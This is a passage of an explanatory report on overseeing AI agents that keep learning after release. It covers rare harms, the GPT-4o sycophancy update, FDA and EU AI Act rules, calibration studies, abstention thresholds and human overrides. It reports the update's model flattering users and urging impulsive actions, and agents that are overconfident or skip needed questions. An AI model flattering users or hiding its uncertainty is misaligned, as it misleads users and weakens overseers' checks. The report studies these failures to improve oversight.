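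The guarantee depends on the future resembling the past. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that it becomes approximate when conditions change, and mention that companies often retrain their advertising systems every day to keep up with such changes. Frequent updates are therefore most useful when conditions are changing, which is also when old records are least reliable for testing them.

### Why rare harms escape

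The lower bound concerns average reward, which a rare harm may hardly affect. Suppose the voucher candidate also causes a loss of 100 in 1 case in 10,000. Its average reward falls by only 0.01, so it is still better on average than the old version. There is about a 10% chance that 1,000 cases include at least one such loss. To be 95% confident that the harm occurs in fewer than 1 case in 10,000, the shop would need about 30,000 cases without the harm.

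The old version may never have taken the harmful action, so its records may contain no examples of it. Thomas and colleagues handle missing actions cautiously by rescaling total rewards so that 0 is the worst possible result and 1 the best, and an action missing from the records adds nothing to the candidate's estimate. This protects users only if the worst result on the scale is as bad as the real harm. But if the shop extends the scale down to −100, the difference between the two versions shrinks to about 0.0006, while the noise from reweighting barely shrinks. The candidate would then need about 2.7 million records to pass.

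Long tasks add another problem because the weights multiply. If an agent makes 20 choices like the one between cash and vouchers, a single record could have a weight of 1.6^20, or about 12,000. A few records would then determine the result, so developers of such agents have to rely more on simulations and limited releases. They can also write tests for dangerous behaviour, but only for behaviour they anticipate.

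### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

ChatGPT users discovered such a gap in April 2025, when an update made the model GPT-4o excessively agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. GPT-4o was not an online learning agent in the strict sense, since OpenAI had released only five major updates in about a year. But the company used user feedback to train new versions, and it tested each version before release.

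The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

The candidate update generally did well on OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. But OpenAI had not asked them to look specifically for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and no test before release measured it. OpenAI weighed the good results against the testers' vague unease and launched the update.

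The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began rolling back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

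The A/B test was weak partly because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that OpenAI had just added to the training reward. A model that had learned to please users would do well on it. The limited release failed for the same reason, since users who enjoy flattery do not report it as a fault. The method of Thomas and colleagues would probably have approved the update too if its reward had been average user ratings.

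The testers' judgement was valuable because it did not depend on those ratings. This does not show that testers are more reliable than metrics in general, since OpenAI does not say how often its testers had doubts about updates that turned out well. Suppose 5% of updates are bad, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of the bad ones and 30% of the good ones. Only about 12% of the updates that worry them would be bad. Cancelling all of these would discard many improvements, so it makes more sense to delay the release and test whether the concern is justified. For example, OpenAI could have presented the model with foolish plans and counted how often it praised them.

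OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, block a launch even when A/B results are good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before release, give hands-on testing more weight, sometimes let volunteers try a version early, and announce even subtle updates. These changes address the specific failure, but OpenAI expects its tests to miss some problems.

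### Rules for software that changes after approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical software seek approval for future changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan contain three parts:

- **The changes:** what the maker intends to modify.
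- **The method:** how it will develop, test and introduce each change.
- **The impact:** an assessment of what the changes could do.

The FDA reviews the plan along with the product. The maker can then make the changes described in the plan without a new application for each one. A company whose software detects strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it every three months on scans from additional hospitals and release a new version only if it reaches a stated accuracy on a fixed set of scans. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr's summary, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, the plan should specify how often updates will occur and whether they will be automatic or manual. Changes outside the plan need a new submission.

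The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules to high-risk systems, which include AI that screens job applicants and some AI in medical devices. The refund agent would probably not count as high-risk. Three of the Act's provisions matter most here.

The European Commission's text of Article 14, on human oversight, requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Where appropriate, they must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for unexpected behaviour, override its output, and stop it safely. Although the article does not require anyone to approve updates, a supervisor who must understand the system's limits needs to know when an update has changed them.

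Article 15(4) requires makers of systems that keep learning to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. A recruitment agent that learns only from the applicants it selects could create such a feedback loop, like the bank that learns only from the loans it makes. The article does not set a specific test for whether makers have addressed these loops.

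Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". For systems that keep learning, it exempts changes that the maker determined in advance and described in the technical documentation for the first assessment. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), an analysis by a Brussels research centre with input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, stresses that these changes must also stay within the limits of the original risk assessment.

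Most of this is not yet in force. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed Articles 14 and 15 to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists directly, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. It did not postpone Article 43, but that article will have little practical effect until those requirements apply, because its assessments check compliance with them. Most systems on the market by the relevant date will come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly.

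### How well the rules fit daily updates

Both the FDA's plans and Article 43(4) could allow daily updates in principle, because the maker describes the changes once and then repeats the procedure. Nobody could hold a full regulatory review every day, so at that pace people approve the test and the release conditions, and software applies them to each version. The first assessment also provides a fixed standard, which helps prevent the gradual decline that can result from comparing each version only with the last.

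There is little experience with such arrangements in medicine. When the FDA first finalised its guidance in December 2024, Healthcare Dive reported that AI devices on the market were "locked", meaning they could not adapt during use. A plan for quarterly retraining is also much easier to write than one for an agent that learns from every patient, because the maker can examine each quarter's data before using it.

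In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the European Commission's research service, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) consider setting a limit in advance on how much a given amount of training could change a model's behaviour. They know of no technique that can do this and doubt that one will appear soon. Their objection is strong if "determined in advance" means predicting the changes themselves, but weaker if a maker can instead promise to reject any version whose measured performance falls outside stated limits. The maker then needs only a good test, although the test can still miss rare or unmeasured harms.

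The rules fit general-purpose models less well. A company can set limits for a system that ranks job applicants, but a chatbot has no single purpose to assess a change against. CERRE points out that such systems generally lack the initial assessment that the Act's comparison depends on. The Act is also unclear about limited releases. It exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions, and CERRE asks for guidance on how this applies to common practices such as A/B tests.

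Approving each system separately can also miss faults in how several systems work together. CERRE describes a hospital that uses one system to estimate patients' risk before surgery and another to watch for deterioration afterwards. The second system uses a more sensitive alarm for patients whom the first rates as high-risk. Suppose the maker of the first system retrains it under an approved plan, and its estimates become more accurate for elderly patients. Some of these patients may now get a lower risk score, and therefore a less sensitive alarm, although nobody has changed or retested the second system. If the first system updated every day, the hospital would need to test each new version together with the second system before using it on patients.

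## Can the agent's own uncertainty be trusted?

Tests before release measure how well a version does overall, but once in use, the agent still has to decide case by case whether to act or ask. If it is most confident where it is wrong, it will not ask about its worst mistakes. That would be a reason to rely less on the agent to ask and more on human monitoring and fixed limits.

Suppose again that an error carries a penalty of 100 and a query a penalty of 5, so the refund agent should ask whenever its chance of error is above 5%. The table shows what happens over 1,000 requests if the agent is overconfident about unusual ones.

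| Requests | Number | Stated chance of error | True chance of error | Agent's choice | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 800 | 1% | 1% | Acts | 8 |
| Slightly unusual | 150 | 4% | 20% | Acts | 30 |
| New product | 50 | 15% | 40% | Asks | 0 |

The agent asks about 50 requests when it should ask about 200. It makes 38 wrong decisions instead of 8, and its total penalty is 4,050 instead of 1,800. Its own estimates predict only 14 errors, so they don't reveal the problem.

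This agent is badly calibrated, but it ranks the requests correctly from least to most risky. The shop could fix the problem by having the agent ask whenever its stated chance of error is above 3%. If the ranking were poor, no threshold would help. An agent that succeeds at 35% of its tasks and gives every task a 35% chance of success is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates are useless for choosing which tasks to hand over. Researchers often measure ranking by the chance that a random success received higher confidence than a random failure (the "ranking score" in this section). A score of 50% is no better than guessing.

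### Four signals and their blind spots

The simplest signal is a probability that the model states in words. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared this with other signals of uncertainty in five open models, using web research and expert-level exam questions. Confidence stated at the end of a task had an average ranking score of 85%, and it beat every measure based on the probabilities of the model's individual words in all 15 combinations of model and test. Stated confidence still tends to be too high. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that an agent that has committed to an action tends to justify it rather than criticise it.

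Another signal is disagreement within an ensemble of models, or of versions of one model, as in UMPIRE. This signal misses mistakes that all the members share. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models forecast success or failure on 100 software tasks. The three agreed on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared forecasts were right.

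A developer can also run a model several times on the same task and check whether its answers agree. Li and colleagues used eight runs per task and found that measures of agreement performed close to stated confidence but beat it only on the exam questions. Eight runs also take eight times as much computing, and checking for agreement misses any mistake the model makes every time. A refund agent that has learned the wrong returns policy would give the same wrong answer in all eight runs.

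Measuring a case's distance from known cases has the advantage of not relying on the model's confidence in its own answer. But it does not detect ambiguity in a familiar type of request, and it fails if the agent does not represent the feature that makes a case unusual, as probably happened in the CoinRun experiment.

### Stated confidence and real success

Some models are now well calibrated on ordinary questions. *GLiDE* (2026) describes a model trained for calibration whose average confidence on benchmark questions was 1.1 percentage points above its accuracy. Nine other models were overconfident by 2.5 to 10.5 points.

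*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 11 models and found them most overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on the easiest. An agent with this pattern would ask for human help needlessly on easy cases and too rarely on hard ones.

Several studies have measured the gap between agents' confidence and their success on harder tasks. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) asked agents for their confidence after they answered research questions. Kaddour and colleagues had a second copy of each model review finished code and estimate the chance that it worked. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra estimate its chances on 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis before trying to settle them. The table gives average stated confidence and actual success in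 percent.

| Task | Model | Stated | Actual | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | GLiDE | 83 | 82 | *GLiDE* |
| Research questions answered with at least 90% confidence | GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.5 | 83 | *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* |
| Software tasks | GPT-5.2-Codex | 73 | 35 | Kaddour and colleagues |
| Software tasks | Gemini 3 Pro | 77 | 22 | Kaddour and colleagues |
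| Software tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61 | 27 | Kaddour and colleagues |
| Web research and exam questions, halfway through | Five open models | 77 | 31 | Li and colleagues |
| Open conjectures | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | 62 | 10 | Khaitan and colleagues |

The conjectures are the most unfamiliar inputs here, since nobody knew the answers. The result partly reflects how the researchers built the list. The model chose problems it gave at least a 50% chance of settling, and choosing by confidence tends to favor overestimates. An agent that asks when unsure is prone to the same bias, because it handles alone the cases where its confidence is highest.

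The model's ranking was more useful than its probabilities. The model settled 4 of the 17 conjectures it rated at 75% or more (24%), compared with 5 of the other 70 (7%). The reviewers of finished code ranked poorly, with ranking scores of only 51% to 58%. For code that failed, 72% of their estimates put the chance of success at 70% or more, so a rule that sent anything below 70% to a person would have missed most of the failures.

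Telling the reviewers to look for bugs cut that share from 72% to 45%. But the instruction lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence about equally for good and bad code, so it did not help tell them apart. A simple statistical rescaling made that model's estimates almost perfectly calibrated without improving the ranking. For Gemini and Claude, confidence fell more on the bad code, but the samples were too small to rule out chance.

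Calibration has improved on some tests. When *Humanity's Last Exam* came out, the models tested had calibration errors above 80 points. The most accurate model on Scale Labs' leaderboard for the exam now gets 54.8% of questions right with a calibration error of 39, while the runner-up gets 46.5% with an error of 20, so a more accurate model is not always better calibrated.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and gives nothing for declining. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67% of the questions correctly and scored 43, which implies about 24 wrong answers per 100 questions. So when it did not answer correctly, it usually gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

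### Confidence during long tasks

Ideally, an agent on a long task notices trouble early enough for someone to help. In the study by Li and colleagues, no signal had an average ranking score above 60% at the halfway point. They attribute this to agents switching their line of search, which happened an average of 8.5 times per task on one set of web-research questions. Confidence in a search that the agent later abandons reveals little about the final answer.

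The agent's confidence predicted failure much better by the end of a task. Flagging every finished task with confidence below 80% caught 46% of the failures, and 95% of the flagged tasks were real failures. Raising the cut-off to 90% caught 76% of the failures, and 88% of the flags were correct. For research that changes nothing in the world, it therefore makes sense to let the agent finish before deciding whether to check its answer. Waiting doesn't work when an early step can do damage, such as deleting a folder.

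Early warnings were better on coding tasks, where three models had halfway ranking scores between 66% and 78%. Li and colleagues suggest this is because commands change files, which makes it harder to start afresh. Other coding studies are less encouraging. Kaddour and colleagues found that the confidence of GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 usually fell as work went on, but by nearly the same amount whether the task succeeded or failed. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) reports that tools that draw on noisy sources, such as web search, also make agents overconfident.

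Barkan and colleagues tested whether models learn from failure to be less sure of themselves. They offered each model nine coding contracts in a row, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. They chose contracts so that the model could complete about half, and showed it the results as it went. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned to turn down more contracts and earned much more, but several other models barely changed, and none lost its overconfidence entirely. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimated chances of success, so the poor results came from errors in those estimates.

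Those models kept the same weights and learned only from the record they were given. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) instead trained agents with a reward for forecasting the outcome accurately, and reports that even a weak agent's confidence became a reliable early signal. This is good evidence that calibration can be improved. But this training requires task outcomes, and an agent with selective feedback sees only some of them.

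### Do agents ask at the right moments?

A badly calibrated agent might still ask good questions, so its questions are worth testing directly. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) uses 300 database and software tasks, each with three to five necessary facts removed or muddled. Agents could question a simulated person, who answered only questions about one of these facts. The table gives percentages, and a task counts as solved if the agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

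| Tasks | Model | Solved with all facts | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Databases | GPT-5.3-Codex | 86 | 5 | 14 | 55 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 86 | 17 | 23 | 54 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89 | 35 | 59 | 36 |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 91 | 39 | 61 | 54 |
| Software | GPT-5.3-Codex | 67 | 2 | 24 | 57 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 67 | 1 | 27 | 52 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85 | 5 | 36 | 48 |
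| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69 | 9 | 35 | 26 |

The low solution rates are partly by design, because an agent had to fill every gap to solve a task. The share of gaps an agent asked about is the better measure, and on software tasks every model asked about less than 40%. Making agents ask all their questions at the start would not help. When Claude Opus 4.6 saw only the description of a database task and could not explore the database, it asked about 11% of the gaps instead of 61%.

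Newer models still have this problem. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for users who leave some requirements unsaid. On tasks that involved finding information, only GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked a question in more than 5% of cases. Of the 609 questions asked across all models and tasks, 53% were about something the user had already said and only 24% about something the user had left out. *iPrefBench* (2026) found that phone agents phrase their questions well but often fail to notice that they need to ask.

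Success rates can hide these failures. *EgoUseBench* (2026) reviewed 78 successful runs in which an agent had to pick an item on a website after an ambiguous request. In 69 of them, the agent guessed correctly when the request could still have meant at least two different items. An online learning agent rewarded for these successes would learn that it didn't need to ask for clarification.

There is less evidence from real use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about 500,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which suggests that its questions track difficulty to some extent. Anthropic cautions that the agent may still stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

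Trinh and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter model to ask about more of the gaps, and penalised it for irrelevant questions. It asked better questions and solved more tasks, including in the domain it had not trained on. The penalty matters because Composer learned to ask needlessly when it wasn't penalised for asking.

### Setting the threshold from the record

Supporters of having the agent ask for help have a statistical reply to these objections. Conformal methods use past data on how the model's probabilities related to the right answers to set a threshold that meets a chosen error rate, so they do not rely on the probabilities themselves being accurate.

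A 2023 paper, *Robots That Ask for Help*, applied the idea to robots that plan with language models and ask a person when several plans remain plausible. Suppose someone tells a robot to fetch "the cup" and there are two cups. To include the right plan 90% of the time, the developers could follow the standard recipe, which *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) sets out in general form:

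1. They collect 99 past commands with known right plans, and note the probability that the model gave to the right plan each time.
2. They sort these probabilities from highest to lowest and take the 90th as the threshold. Suppose it is 0.15.
3. For a new command, the robot keeps every plan with a probability of at least 0.15. If exactly one remains, it acts. Otherwise it asks.

If the model gives 0.55 to the blue cup and 0.35 to the white one, the robot keeps both plans and asks, but if it gives them 0.92 and 0.05, the robot keeps only the first and acts. Provided the new command resembles the old ones, the probability the model gives its right plan is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so there is a 90% chance that the robot keeps that plan. This guarantee holds even if the model is overconfident. Such a model will often have given right plans a low probability,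 which lowers the threshold, so the robot keeps more plans and asks more often.

The 10% error allowance covers all commands, including those where the robot asks. Suppose it asks about 600 of 1,000 commands and acts on the other 400. All 100 permitted errors could fall among those 400, making the error rate 25% when the robot acts. For this reason, *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* aims to control the error rate among only the answered cases.

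Even then, a weak agent must hand over many cases. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) cites a lower limit on how many. If the agent is wrong in a share m of all cases and the target error rate on the cases it keeps is a, it must abstain in at least (m − a)/(1 − a) of all cases. With 30% errors and a 10% target, that is 22%, and the agent can abstain that rarely only if its uncertainty is higher on every case it would get wrong than on any it would get right.

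The assumption that new cases resemble old ones is a bigger problem for an online learning agent. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) found that the guarantee could fail when only a model's numerical precision or the randomness of its answers changed, and the questions still came from the same source. Updating the agent's weights changes the model more than either of these.

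### Thresholds that move with the agent

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, handles change by adjusting the threshold after each result. In a simplified version for an agent that either acts or asks, the target is a 10% error rate among its actions. The confidence threshold starts at 0.5, rises by 0.009 after each wrong action and falls by 0.001 after each right one, so the changes cancel out when one action in ten is wrong.

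The threshold can rise by only about 0.51 in total, because once it passes 1 the agent asks every time and makes no more errors of its own. So the number of errors can exceed 10% of the number of actions by at most about 51, however bad the confidence scores are. That limits the error rate to about 15% after 1,000 actions and about 10.5% after 10,000. These limits hold even if future cases don't resemble past ones, but someone has to find out whether each action was right.

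Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, study a question-answering system that receives less feedback. Users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to an answer, but if the system says "I don't know", it gets no feedback on whether its answer would have been right. An adversary may choose the questions after watching how the system behaves. Their method, ExAUL, keeps a weight for each of 1,000 possible thresholds. For each question, it draws a threshold at random according to the weights, answers if its confidence score meets that threshold, and then updates the weights based on the thresholds' losses.

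With a target of 5% errors over 30,000 questions, a right answer has a loss of 0, abstaining has a loss of about 0.055, and a wrong answer has a loss of about 0.99. These losses are close to the penalties in Chow's rule when the penalty for a query is about an eighteenth of the penalty for an error. ExAUL can also work out the loss of many thresholds from each reaction. If the system answers with a score of 0.7 and gets a thumbs-down, every threshold up to 0.7 would have led to the same bad answer, so ExAUL can update all of them.

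The guarantee comes from comparing the system with one that never answers and so makes no errors. Never answering is one of the listed options, a threshold of 1, so a system with low regret cannot do much worse than it. Since wrong answers have by far the largest loss, the system cannot give many more of them than the target allows.

Lee and colleagues prove that the error rate's excess over the target shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, but the guarantee is loose. If the system answers half of 30,000 questions, their formula limits the error rate to about 19% with 95% confidence, against a target of 5%. Reducing the excess to one percentage point would take about six million questions.

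ExAUL did much better in practice. In simulated conversations with a target error rate of 10%, GPT-5.4 had an error rate of about 11% after 15,000 questions with ExAUL, compared with about 19% when it answered everything. The error rate with ExAUL also stayed below a 20% target when another model adapted its questions to cause errors. ExAUL still works with poor confidence scores, but it abstains more often and takes longer to approach the target.

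The reactions in these experiments came from a language model that had the right answers and agreed with human annotators about 92% of the time. Real users may give a thumbs-up to a wrong answer that sounds convincing, and ExAUL would count that answer as a success. ExAUL also relies on getting feedback when the system answers. An agent that gets feedback only when it requests it needs random checks like those in SOS.

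### Why an average does not protect one patient

All these guarantees apply over a long run of cases, so an agent can meet its target overall and still make far more errors on hard cases. In one experiment, Lee and colleagues mixed an easy set of questions with a harder one and set a target error rate of 10%. When a fifth of the questions were hard, GPT-5.4's overall error rate was 7%, below the target. But across the mixtures they tried, error rates were about 16% to 21% on the hard questions and 5% to 7% on the easy ones.

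A 1% error target over 10,000 patients permits 100 wrong doses, and all 100 could go to people with the same rare condition. A moving threshold responds to a fatal dose only after the patient has received it. A hospital could set separate targets for different groups, but a rare group might have too few cases for the guarantee to be useful. For decisions where one error is intolerable, the hospital would do better to require a doctor's approval every time, however confident the agent is.

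### Measuring the questions that agents do not ask

Benchmarks have shown that agents often fail to ask questions when they should, but the benchmark tasks are artificial and the models change every few months. Anthropic's figures come from real use, but they cover only the questions that Claude Code asked, leaving out any it should have asked but didn't. We still need to measure how often agents miss such questions in real use, and random checks could provide that evidence. Staff would take a random sample of the cases an agent handled alone and decide them again without seeing what the agent did.

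Suppose an agent handles 100,000 requests alone, and staff find 40 wrong decisions in a random sample of 2,000. This 2% error rate implies about 2,000 wrong decisions in total, give or take 600. If the agent's queries prevented 500 errors over the same period, then even with a 2% error rate, it asked for help in only about a fifth of the cases where it needed it.

Random checks are less effective at detecting rare disasters. If staff find no fatal errors in 2,000 cases, the true number among 100,000 could still be as high as 150. Staff would also need to sample unfamiliar requests more heavily, since an agent can be reliable on ordinary cases but not on these, and repeat the checks after updates, since it can lose its calibration as it learns. If the share of missed queries stayed low under those conditions, people would have good reason to let the agent decide when to ask. If the share were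 close to the four fifths in this example, they would have to find most of the errors some other way.

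## Do people who override the agent improve the outcome?

If an agent fails to ask about most of its mistakes, people have to find them another way, and the usual solution is to let someone override the agent. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to override high-risk systems. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. They miss errors, defer to the system when they shouldn't, and override it when it is right.

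Green also argues that ineffective oversight gives a false sense of security. An agency that would hesitate to let a doubtful algorithm decide alone may adopt it because a person signs off on each decision. If a decision goes wrong, the agency and the algorithm's maker can blame that person. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to produce evidence that its form of oversight works.

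People rely on automated advice both too much and too little, so telling them to be more sceptical is not an obvious remedy. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reviews research on both errors. Under automation bias, people follow a recommendation despite available information that it is wrong, or miss a problem because the system did not flag it. Under algorithm aversion, people who have seen a system err stop using its advice, even when it is more accurate than they are.

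A recommendation can also change a decision without giving the person new information about the case. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compares bail cases with and without an explicit recommendation to the judge. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. Albright suggests that recommendations change the consequences of a decision for the judge, presumably because a judge who followed official advice gets less blame if the defendant reoffends.

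### Judges who overrule a risk score

The most detailed field evidence comes from *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), which covers 37,855 bail cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ended, and recommended release or detention. Judges made the decisions, and they overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

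A strict judge will see little misconduct simply by releasing few people, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared those decisions with releasing the 80% who had the lowest risk scores.

This comparison is difficult because nobody knows how a detained defendant would have behaved if released, a problem called selective feedback. The researchers addressed it by using the court's rota, which assigned judges to cases almost at random within a shift. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given score, so their results came close to showing what would happen if everyone below it were released. The researchers drew a line through all the judges' results and extended it to a release rate of 100%, repeating this for a range of scores.

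Overrides raised the misconduct rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

The more accurate and less accurate judges overrode the algorithm equally often and for similar-looking defendants, and had similar politics and years of experience. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the more accurate judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the less accurate judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they detained more low-risk defendants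 in unrelated cases.

This is strong evidence against letting every supervisor override freely, although it depends on extrapolating the line correctly. It does not show that people with better information would do as badly. These judges usually decided from a written report before a hearing of less than five minutes, so they had little chance to learn anything new. The court also could not restrict overrides to the best 10% of judges, because the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify them.

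Stronger incentives don't seem to improve outcomes. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) reports that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed, and the judges soon returned to their usual habits after the vote.

### Managers, merchants and hotline staff

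Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, found a similar pattern at 15 firms that hired for the same kind of low-skilled service job. An online test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they preferred. An exception meant hiring a lower-rated applicant while a higher-rated one was not hired. If managers made exceptions only when their judgment was better than the test's rating, those who made more exceptions should have hired better workers.

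Managers who overrode the test more often had worse outcomes. Among 445 managers, a rate of exceptions one standard deviation higher was associated with 6% to 7% shorter stays in the job. Introducing the test lengthened stays by about 26% at locations with an average rate of exceptions, but by only about 9% at locations one standard deviation above the average.

Hoffman and colleagues did not assign exceptions at random. They also could not see job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have been green applicants turning the job down. But the result held when they looked only at groups with at least as many green applicants as hires. Among applicants whom managers first passed over and hired later, green applicants stayed 14% longer and yellow applicants 12% longer than the red applicants hired ahead of them. At the firms that recorded hourly output, managers who made more exceptions did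 not hire noticeably more productive workers.

Overrides can help with some decisions and hurt with others. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, studied a car-parts retailer whose merchants could override a data-driven tool. The overrides cut profitability by 5.77% overall, lowering it for mature and declining products but raising it for products whose sales were still growing. A likely reason is that a tool has little sales history for a newer product, while a merchant may know why customers have started to ask for it.

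The best field evidence in favour of overrides comes from De-Arteaga and colleagues' study of a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff used a risk score from 1 to 20 to help decide which calls to investigate. After the tool's launch in 2016, the county discovered that a software fault had fed the scoring tool some wrong inputs, often zeros in place of real counts, so staff had unknowingly seen some wrong scores.

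The hotline staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even in the highest-risk cases, where they needed a supervisor's approval to decide against an investigation. Unlike the judges, they had plenty of information besides the score, because they had heard the call and could look up the family's records. However, a "wrong" score here means one that differs from what the model would have produced with correct inputs. The result shows that staff noticed bad inputs, but not that their decisions were better for children than a properly working model's would have been.

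People may also catch errors in only one direction. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on sentencing in Maryland, where human error had made some recommendations wrong. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly harsh but follow those that were mistakenly lenient on violent offences.

### When an override helps

An override improves the expected outcome if the supervisor is more likely than the agent to be right about that case. The supervisor may have information that the agent lacks, as the hotline staff did, or may use the same information better in that case. Without either advantage, the supervisor's overrides are likely to add more mistakes than they correct.

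Suppose the refund agent decides 1,000 requests and gets 90% of them right. It flags 100 of them as doubtful and gets 60% of those right. A human reviewer is right 80% of the time on every kind of request.

| Requests | Number | Agent right | Reviewer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 60 | 80 |
| Not flagged | 900 | 840 | 720 |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 800 |

If the reviewer decides only the flagged requests, the shop gets 80 + 840 = 920 right, which is 20 more than the agent alone. If the reviewer decides everything, the shop gets only 800 right. So whether the reviewer helps depends on which cases they decide, and on how well the agent chooses which requests to flag. If the agent flagged requests at random, it would get about 90 of the 100 right on its own, and the reviewer would make the results worse there too.

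When there are only two possible decisions and the agent and the reviewer disagree, one of them must be right, so overrides raise accuracy if the reviewer is right in more than half of the disagreements. If their errors are independent within the flagged group and within the unflagged group, they disagree on 44 flagged requests, and the reviewer is right on 32 of them (73%). They also disagree on 216 unflagged requests, and the reviewer is right on only 48 of those (22%).

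A reviewer who is usually wrong can still be worth having if one kind of error costs more than the other. With the earlier costs of 100 for a wrongly approved refund and 20 for a wrongly refused one, blocking an approval lowers the expected cost whenever the approval has more than a one-in-six chance of being wrong. This is a good argument for letting people stop dangerous actions even if most of their alarms are false, but not for letting them force through actions the agent has declined.

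Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, tested the condition on a much larger scale by combining the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone by 0.23. When people were better at the task than the AI, the combination did better than people alone by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

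In one of these experiments, the AI was 73% accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People spotted fake reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI's help, so the AI would have done better without them. At identifying birds, people were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI.

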